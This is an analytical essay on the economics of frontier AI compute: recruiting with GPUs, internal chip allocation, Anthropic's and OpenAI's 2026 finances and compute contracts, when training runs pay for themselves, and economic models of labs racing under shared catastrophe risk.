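That is about 0.03% of the estimated compute for Astra's training run. The calculation leaves out the compute the agents used for reading, which could be large because they sent one another 2.7 million messages and could consult a stored copy of the internet. Even if reading made the total 100 times higher, the total would be less than 3% of Astra's training compute.

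The proof did depend on training in another way. OpenAI describes the internal model as significantly more capable than Astra, and switched the agents to a further-trained version during the effort. The model had been in training for only four days when the effort began, so it probably started from an existing model, but OpenAI hasn't given the size of the run. Someone could test how much the extra training mattered by giving Astra the same problem, number of agents and 88 hours. Without that test, we can't tell whether the next famous result will go to the lab with the largest training run or the one that puts the most agents on the right problem.

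If every lab kept its training runs at today's size, labs would still want to be first to solve open problems. They could compete by running more agents or organizing them better.

### Compute per researcher

A famous result also shows rival labs whom to hire. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Meta hired three of the engineers behind it right after Google announced the result, according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025).

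Zuckerberg has been the most open about using compute to recruit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that he told an interviewer that having the most compute per researcher helped Meta attract the best people as well as do the work. He said job candidates used to ask how large a team they would lead, but now wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs," according to Windows Central. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he told investors that new recruits would have "unparalleled compute" as the company built several data centers of more than a gigawatt each.

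Zuckerberg had reasons to put it this way. Meta was offering recruits enormous sums, and saying they came for the chips flattered both sides more than saying they came for the money. It also gave investors another reason to accept the cost of the data centers. But researchers at other labs describe the same need, which makes sense because researchers who can test ten ideas a month will probably discover more than those who have to wait for chips. The median accepted paper in Hao and colleagues' study used four GPUs, so someone coming from a university may never have had more than a few.

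Compute alone is not enough to attract or keep people. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, wrote in July 2025 that Meta was going from very little compute per researcher to a great deal. Meta still needed the pay packages. *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay from the investor Sequoia Capital, points to Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek as newer labs that presented talent, rather than raw compute, as their main advantage. Some researchers evidently joined them even though other labs had larger clusters.

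Extra chips make a lab's researchers more productive whatever other labs do. They also help the lab recruit, but that benefit depends on how much compute its rivals offer. If Meta doubles its compute per researcher, OpenAI's job offers look worse by comparison even though nothing at OpenAI has changed, and OpenAI may have to buy more chips or pay higher salaries.

Researchers want chips for experiments, and a large training run leaves fewer for them. Suppose a lab has 500,000 H100-equivalents for R&D and 1,000 researchers, or 500 chips each. A run the size of Astra's would occupy about 250,000 for several months, leaving 250 for each researcher. A lab that wanted only to impress recruits would buy more chips and keep its final runs small, or it would hire fewer people. A large run would still attract researchers who want to work on the largest model in the world.

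No public study has tested how much compute affects researchers' choice of employer. The evidence consists of statements by people with a commercial interest and anecdotes about individual moves. A lab's chips sometimes arrive late for reasons unrelated to its research, such as construction delays. If candidates then turned down its job offers more often than usual while pay stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that compute matters to them. Only the labs have the records to check this.

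### Competition for chips inside a lab

Researchers within a lab compete with one another for compute. Brockman said every team at OpenAI had people whose productivity depended directly on how much compute they had, and that allocating it caused the company's most intense internal conversations (Kim, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He has also called dividing up the chips "pain and suffering," according to Fortune (2026). The same article reports that GPUs are scarce even for researchers at Nvidia, which designs them.

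A popular product can leave a lab's researchers with fewer chips, at least until its revenue pays for more. In Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman explains that demand for services such as image generation was making it hard for OpenAI to invest in research.

A team can lose the competition for compute even when executives have publicly promised it a share. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over four years. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that much, and instead got far less through the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter.

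Within any one quarter, a lab's supply of chips is roughly fixed, so giving one team more means giving another less. Executives can ease the dispute by buying more chips, since every team can then get an increase without anyone losing a project. This may be one reason why labs' total compute has grown so much faster than their largest runs. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman suggests that if the leading labs' models keep improving at about the same pace, the lab with the most compute will win in the end. His company, OpenAI, had staked its strategy on having more compute than its rivals.

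These accounts make it fairly certain that researchers want more chips than they get and that executives hear about it constantly. They don't show that this pressure has made any final training run larger. Final runs use the same chips as experiments, so a research team worried about its own share has good reason to argue for a smaller run.

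## Customers, investors and compute contracts

Customers and investors pay for the chips that AI labs use to train models. A lab raises capital, spends it on compute, trains a better model and sells access to it. The revenue helps pay for the next training run. A higher valuation also helps, because it lets the lab raise more money while selling a smaller share of itself.

Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing gives the most detailed public view of this cycle. When the company filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In November Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, valuing the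 company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

By Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of its investors' money before the listing, so customers had covered most of its costs. The rest mainly let it sign contracts for much more compute than its customers were paying for at the time.

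### When a run pays for itself

A larger training run pays for itself if:

extra monthly profit × months before rivals catch up > cost of the run

The extra profit is the difference between what the lab earns with the new model and what it would have earned without it, after paying for inference. To take invented numbers, suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the new model brings in an extra $500 million a month, of which $300 million goes on inference. The extra profit is $200 million a month, so the lab needs a five-month lead to recover the cost of the run. If rivals catch up after four months, the lab loses $200 million.

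A lead usually fades gradually. If the extra profit falls steadily from $200 million a month to zero over eight months, it totals $800 million, which is less than the $1 billion the run cost. But some of the profit may outlast the lead, because the model can do work that nobody would have paid for before. If the extra profit falls steadily to $50 million a month over the same period and stays there, the lab earns back its $1 billion after eight months and makes money from then on.

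Competition can also make a larger training run worthwhile when it otherwise would not be. Suppose a rival's next model is about to take away $250 million a month of a lab's profit, and a $1 billion run would only prevent that loss. The run would pay for itself in four months. If both labs reason this way, each spends $1 billion to keep the profit it already had.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-6 Astra's training run cost. The estimate of its size implies about 130 days on 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost about $1.25 billion at an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $5.65 billion a month. If a run like Astra's raised the revenue of a company that size by 10%, it would bring in $565 million a month. The payback time depends on the profit margin. *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* gives a Morningstar analyst's estimate of 44% for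 Anthropic, made before the prospectus came out. The prospectus implies a margin of about 85%, if the $2.4 billion given in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) covers the whole cost of serving customers in the first half of the year. At those margins, the run would pay for itself in 2.6 to 5 months.

That is close to the 2.6 to 4.8 months that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives between a leading lab's advances, and a lead may be shorter with several labs competing. A year earlier, when Anthropic's revenue was about $460 million a month, the same 10% increase would have taken between two and a half and five years to cover the cost of the same run. The more customers a lab has, the larger the run that a given improvement can pay for. A lab with fast-growing sales would therefore train larger models even if it had no rivals.

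The calculation looks worse once it includes research. If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute spending, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the whole program behind an Astra-sized run would cost about $12.5 billion, and revenue would have to double to repay it as quickly. An executive deciding whether to start the final run can ignore the research bill because the lab has already paid it, but an investor deciding whether to fund the lab has to count it. A lab can therefore lose money overall even if it was right to approve every final run.

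### The price of the best model

Customers pay much more for the strongest models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) lists OpenRouter prices as of June 19, 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $30.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $25.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | $10.00 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | $4.10 |
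| Mistral Large (Mistral) | $1.50 |

OpenAI charged three times as much for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.1. Some of the difference may cover higher running costs rather than add to profit.

Customers also pay for things that a larger training run doesn't provide. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Models whose weights anyone can download cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet they consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens, according to a passage that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Many customers were therefore paying about ten times as much for a model that was no better on tests. They may have valued reliability, support or a familiar supplier, all of which a lab can offer without training a larger model.

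More expensive models tend to be more capable. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 20 models in September and October 2026 and found that scores rose with the logarithm of price. The correlation was 0.69, so price accounted for about half of the variation in scores. There were large exceptions. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 and cost 12 times as much.

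The premium for any level of ability soon shrinks. In a later version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Customers have used part of the saving to buy better models. The median intelligence score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to a passage asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. A lab that stopped improving its models would have to keep cutting its prices, while one that kept improving them could still find buyers at the top of the market.

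Cutting prices is a poor substitute for a better model if Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimates are right. They estimate that short-run price elasticity is just above one, so a 10% price cut would raise usage by a little over 10%. Revenue would barely change, and the lab would have more tokens to serve. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. But it compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often weaker, so it can't show what would happen if a lab cut the price of one model. Demirer and colleagues' estimate is more useful here.

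### Whether customers leave

Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined model use within applications and found that model versions lost share because applications switched to other versions, rather than because some applications grew and others shrank. Some applications must have switched to a newer model from the same lab, in which case the lab didn't lose the customer.

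Customers can leave a supplier more easily when they already use several. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications on OpenRouter commonly use more than one model. But most firms in Demirer and colleagues' data concentrated on a single model, so they seem to have tried others without relying on them permanently. OpenRouter also attracts the customers who most want to be able to switch. Its data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* predicts that these companies will switch more slowly.

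Anthropic's sales in 2026 are a partial test of whether customers leave a lab when its models fall behind. Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second, then 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because Anthropic's models had become weaker relative to others. Users disliked several Claude releases, and Astra impressed them. But Astra came out in September, too late to affect most of the quarter, and percentage growth tends to slow as a company gets larger. Growth of 47% in three months also suggests that few customers were leaving. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much.

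Those customers could still leave quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn reports, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. There is good evidence that small developers switch, but only weak evidence that the large customers who matter most to a lab's revenue do. Executives may plan for a sudden loss of customers anyway, because they would have to order the compute for a better model long before they knew whether customers would leave.

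### Whether models earn back their cost

No lab publishes accounts for a single model, and a lab's overall losses are a poor guide to whether each model makes money. Suppose a lab builds one model a year, each costing three times as much as the last and earning back twice its cost the following year. If the first model costs $1 billion, the lab earns $2 billion from it in the second year and spends $3 billion on the next. In the third year it earns $6 billion and spends $9 billion. Every model is profitable, yet the annual loss grows from $1 billion to $3 billion. If the lab then holds its spending at $9 billion, it makes a $9 billion profit in the fourth year. Its losses in the first three years would be the same if the third model then failed.

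Anthropic has come close to paying for its next models out of the revenue from its current ones. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after all research spending. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, which it attributed mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Over nine months its operating loss was about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion. The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz explains that this was almost entirely an accounting effect, which arose because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into stock and the stock had become more valuable.

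OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) summarizes. Its quarterly operating loss had reached $13.5 billion by late 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). The two labs have competing products and similar access to chips but have had very different results, so heavy spending on compute evidently doesn't guarantee a particular return.

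### Serving customers or building the next model

Labs may be doing much of this spending because customers want more than they can serve, rather than in response to rivals. Anthropic's short-term contracts support this explanation, because a company that could wait for cheaper chips would have little reason to pay extra.

Anthropic's accounts support it less well. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue (about $9.0 billion) in the first half of 2026, down from about twice revenue a year earlier. If serving customers took $2.4 billion, about three quarters of the spending went on something else, mostly research and training. Kahn reports $9.7 billion for research compute alone, which is more than Zinner's total for all compute, so the two figures must cover different things. By either figure, Anthropic spent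 much more on compute for future models than on compute for serving existing customers.

Existing demand therefore explains only part of the growth in Anthropic's compute. Demand explains more of the growth at OpenAI, where inference used about half of all compute in 2025. Neither company's accounts show how much of the research compute went into final training runs.

### Nine hundred billion dollars of commitments

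By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic can leave some of its contracts with main suppliers more easily than others. The table lists the terms Zinner reports, with Rijo's updated figure for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | How Anthropic can leave early |
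|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract, or for capacity it never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

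Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the chips. Across all its commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. After that, the payments average about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030. Anthropic would need about $234 billion of revenue a year to keep earning about two dollars for every dollar it spends on compute, as it did in the second quarter. Morningstar's analyst cited projections of up to $200 billion for 2028, so the plan requires very fast growth, but no more than the company's backers already expect.

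As of June 2026, customers had signed contracts worth $10.8 billion in future revenue to Anthropic, about 1% of what the company has since committed to spend.

In its prospectus's risk factors, Anthropic says it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" to develop and sell frontier models (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also says it must "expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments, but expects its growth rate to decline. Its suppliers also need compute for their own AI products and might put those first when chips are scarce. Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the long-term benefit of humanity alongside shareholders' returns. This gives them some freedom to accept lower returns, but the company must still honor its contracts with suppliers such as Google.

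OpenAI's plans are at least as large. According to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026), OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of compute spending, then raised the figure to $856 billion in a July presentation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at $750 billion through 2030, compared with $451.6 billion for Anthropic over about the same period. Plans are easier to abandon than contracts, and OpenAI hasn't published its contracts in the detail that a stock market listing requires.

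### What large contracts do besides supply chips

A lab that signs a contract to pay for chips whether or not it uses them signals to investors that it expects many customers, because signing would be reckless if it expected few. OpenAI has presented its compute to investors as an advantage over Anthropic, and some financing is tied directly to compute. Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones. Google's offer of up to $20 billion depends partly on revenue targets instead.

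Investors don't seem to be impressed by large compute contracts alone. Anthropic owed about $900 billion but still sold its shares above the expected price range, after its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. OpenAI expanded its compute plans in July and had trouble raising money in the fall. A lab can use a large contract to show confidence while its sales are growing quickly, but the contract looks like a liability if sales disappoint.

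Contracts also make it expensive to slow down, though the cost depends on what a lab stops doing. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months average $5.9 billion a month. If research takes three quarters of that capacity, and final runs take a tenth of the research, stopping all research would leave Anthropic with $4.4 billion of compute a month to reuse. Calling off only the final runs would free about $440 million a month, which it could easily give to other researchers or to customers. The contracts are therefore a strong reason to keep using compute but only a weak one to train larger models. Anthropic could also leave its SpaceXAI contracts within months, though SpaceXAI can cancel them too.

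### Why cloud companies would rather build too much

Cloud companies have their own reasons to expand. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told analysts that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He argued that Alphabet could find other uses for any capacity it didn't need. His statement is more than two years old, and he was defending his own budget.

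A standard formula for ordering stock under uncertain demand shows how much this asymmetry matters:

best chance of having enough = cost of a shortage / (cost of a shortage + cost of an excess)

If a cloud company loses three times as much from being one chip short as from owning one chip too many, it should build enough capacity to meet demand in 75% of the cases it can foresee. In most of those cases it will have spare chips, which it will be keen to rent to a lab.

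Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the opposite policy. He said in December 2025 that the company had to arrange compute years before it knew how much revenue it would bring in. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay for its compute if demand fell short. By the formula, planning that low makes sense only if excess compute costs about nine times as much as a shortage. That ratio is plausible for a company that excess compute could bankrupt, but Google could absorb the loss.

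A company that plans for low growth will often run short of compute, and Anthropic apparently did. The $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter was probably one cost of its caution. Its $900.9 billion of commitments could still be cautious for a company whose revenue has just grown twelvefold.

Minimum payments shift much of the risk of overbuilding from cloud companies to labs, but not all of it, because a bankrupt lab can't pay. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI and would lose as both a supplier and a shareholder if OpenAI failed.

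### Investor doubts in the fall of 2026

People who call the AI boom a bubble mean that investors are paying for capacity that will never bring in the expected revenue. OpenAI gave them more reason to worry in early December. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company was on course to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, about 80% above its forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's funding round kept shrinking and its stock market listing was delayed until 2027. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, less than half of its projected cash burn for 2026. OpenAI responded that its annualized revenue from business customers had doubled.

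Investors were much happier with Anthropic. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors were evidently distinguishing between a lab whose revenue nearly covered its costs and one whose revenue didn't, rather than turning against spending on compute in general.

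Even so, Morningstar's analyst had listed several things that would have to go right for Anthropic. Its margin would have to rise from an estimated 44% to 70%, and customers who switch back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI would have to settle on one. Anthropic would also need to have some cash left for shareholders after paying for the next generation of compute. This last requirement bears most directly on the payback condition. If each lead lasts only long enough to pay for the run that produced it, labs can grow for years without earning much for their owners, and most of the benefit goes to customers and chip suppliers.

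Another worry is that suppliers are funding labs' purchases from them. The amounts are large but cover only a minority of the contracts' value. Google's 2026 agreement with Anthropic provides up to $30 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. Google has already invested $10 billion of that. Amazon's agreement provides up to $20 billion, or 18% of Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. The rest has to come from customers or other investors.

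Chips also seemed to be getting easier to obtain. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates at the start of December, after rents had risen earlier in the year. Cheaper chips would hurt a lab that had promised to pay 2026 prices until 2036, because a rival could rent the same capacity for less. They would also lower the costs in the payback condition for everyone. If demand also fell, labs might use their idle chips for very large training runs until they ran short of money to renew their contracts.

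## Why a lab speeds up when it has rivals

Customers and investors pay more to a lab that is ahead, so a lab with rivals has a reason to hurry. Economists have modeled how strong that reason can be. In their newest models, speed also raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin every lab, and labs may keep racing even when they would all gain by slowing down. Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions, so real labs may not be in that position.

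### From patents to AI

In the late 1970s, economists such as Glenn Loury began to model firms racing for a patent. One firm gets the patent and the others get nothing, so part of each firm's effort goes into taking the prize from its rivals. Later models let firms watch one another's progress, and a firm that fell too far behind might become discouraged. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that research never endangers anyone else in these models.

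*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster to the race. In its model, each of n teams has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The paper calls e "enmity", a measure of how much a team minds losing.

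Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its precautions slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team was going to win with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

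s = μ / (e × n)

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a precaution level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster with two teams rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Teams in this model can't buy more chips or work harder. They can go faster only by being less careful, so the model explains why a race might be dangerous better than it explains why labs spend so much.

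### Why being first might be decisive

A patent gives the winner a legal monopoly, whereas an AI lab's rivals often catch up within months. The argument that the prize in AI is much larger depends on the prospect of AI that can do AI research. The first lab to have it could use its models to develop their successors, and its lead might then grow instead of shrinking. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic holds a milder version of this belief, expecting to lose to its rivals unless AI does the work of improving AI.

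Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period from when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering to when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that better models speed up research, so that by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. At full speed the period takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the progress and about three for the second.

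A rival three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished, but it would finish three months later. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those three months to do something its rivals can't undo, such as tying up the most valuable customers or improving its models even faster. Gan's own baseline assumes a much smaller advantage. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the main commercial prize 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level.

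### What a month of delay costs

Each lab in Gan's model decides what share of its compute to put into making its AI systems more capable. A larger share lets the lab finish sooner but gives safety researchers less time to learn how to control each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1.39 gives a 75% chance. The "value of a month," V, is how much H would fall if every lab took one month longer. If V is 8%, H falls by 0.08.

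The baseline has three labs (N = 3). Each has a business worth B if there is no catastrophe, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3B. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value, which Gan writes as π = 0.5. Before anyone pulls ahead, a lab's stake is worth 2B, with B from its own business and B from a one-third chance of winning the prize.

If one lab takes a month longer and its rivals do not, it waits longer for its money and is less likely to win the prize. The wait costs it 0.25% of its stake at Gan's monthly discount rate, r. Gan's contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075, so each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A one-month lag lowers the lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it another 2.5% of its stake, for a total of 2.75%.

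In return, the world becomes a little safer, but only one lab of the three has slowed down, so the hazard falls by V/3. The lab accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%. In general, the condition is:

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

For the baseline, this gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

If a common rule makes all three labs take a month longer, none loses ground to another and each gets the full benefit of the lower hazard, so the delay is worthwhile for them whenever V is at least r, or 0.25%. A racing lab therefore needs 33 times as much added safety to justify a month's delay as it would under the common rule. At racing speed, if all three took one more month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%, but no lab would gain by slowing down alone.

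These are the outcomes Gan calculates:

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the one that would maximize the labs' combined earnings. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and what customers would lose by waiting for better models.

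The prize and the shared danger make each other worse, so the share of the danger that comes from the contest depends on which problem is corrected first, and there is no single correct answer. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's result. If each lab first has to count all of the hazard its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan gives both shares and their average, 65%.

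### More labs, one cautious lab, and shared discoveries

Going from two labs to four raises the threshold from 5.0% to 10.6%. Racing labs then put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows, instead of 11%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 81%. In these calculations, Gan holds the total hazard constant at any given common speed, so an extra lab changes only the incentives. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, adding labs beyond three can lead each one to do less research, although total risk still rises in the cases he tried.

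One lab can achieve little by being cautious alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% under the common rule. The other two slow because each now has one serious rival instead of two, which lowers its threshold to about 7.5%.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help it win the prize. Each lab's discoveries would also make every other lab's models more dangerous, so each lab would bear the full hazard of its own research. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with delays, that labs would keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would read the results too.

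If labs compete through scale, the lab with the most chips could stay ahead even if every lab published everything, because a rival that reads about a new training method still needs the chips to use it. Gan's result requires labs to share their progress itself, which in practice might mean giving one another finished models.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't change the threshold. If it led every lab to raise safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be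 4%.

The rise to 75% partly reflects what the model leaves out. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so they lose no revenue when they give up the compute for it. A real lab would lose revenue it needs to pay for its chips. Gan also doesn't model what auditors might find or what would happen if they found something alarming.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan chose the contest sensitivity, κ, to fit an assumed speed rather than estimating it from the behavior of labs. He assumed that racing labs would put half of their compute into capability research and calculated that the value of a month at that speed would be 8.3%. The wait for money and the shared hazard explain only 0.75% of this, so he set κ high enough for the contest to supply the rest. His result shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to go that fast despite that much danger,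 but not whether they would.

The 18 months and the 75% are also inputs. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based the figures on judgment. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the racing threshold is 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's threshold, and the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

If the risk of catastrophe is below about 12%, labs would put more than half of their compute into research even if they gained nothing by being first, because each would bear only a third of a small risk. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5–10%. Those estimates don't assume full-speed development, and he argues that the figure for his scenario should be higher. But someone who thinks the risk is only 5% can explain why labs hurry without assuming fierce competition.

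### When labs might slow down on their own

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh let two labs change speed at any moment and react to each other, and find that self-interest alone can sometimes make both slow down.

In their model, society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than a lab's top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced lab stays at or below the level society can handle. Above it, a disaster that would end both labs' profits becomes possible. A lab's profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. If the hazard above the safe level is a constant, λ, there are three cases:

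- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the labs race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, they can keep pace with safety, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer stable.

If the hazard is smaller than the extra growth in profit that both labs get when both race, they prefer racing together to slowing down together. If it is larger than that, but smaller than the growth one lab gives up by slowing down while its rival races, both labs would be better off slowing down, but each wants to race if it expects the other to.

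Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.9, two labs that are level with each other each get 0.40 per unit of their starting profit if both slow down, and 0.34 if both race. They can both keep to the slower pace if each would respond to the other speeding up by racing forever. If neither trusts the other to hold back, they can both keep racing, even though both would get more by slowing down.

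The middle range exists only because a rival's progress hurts a lab's profits. Its width is (1 − g)β, so if each lab's rewards depended only on its own progress, β would be zero and the range would disappear. Labs might still race when the hazard was low, but they would do so because both gained.

Even a high hazard doesn't guarantee restraint. If the leading lab is already far beyond what society can handle, it may prefer to keep racing because safety would take so long to catch up. Nobody has measured λ, so Fudenberg and Koh can't say which range today's labs are in.

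Secrecy makes restraint harder. If labs can see only the models their rivals have released, a lab could race in private and have a lasting lead by the time its rival noticed. In the middle range, labs can therefore hold back together only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. Labs do have stronger unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside labs could shorten the delay.

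Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals made a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. But their teams choose once and can't respond to what rivals do later, so knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to take more risks. When labs can keep responding, the same information lets them check that a rival is still holding back.

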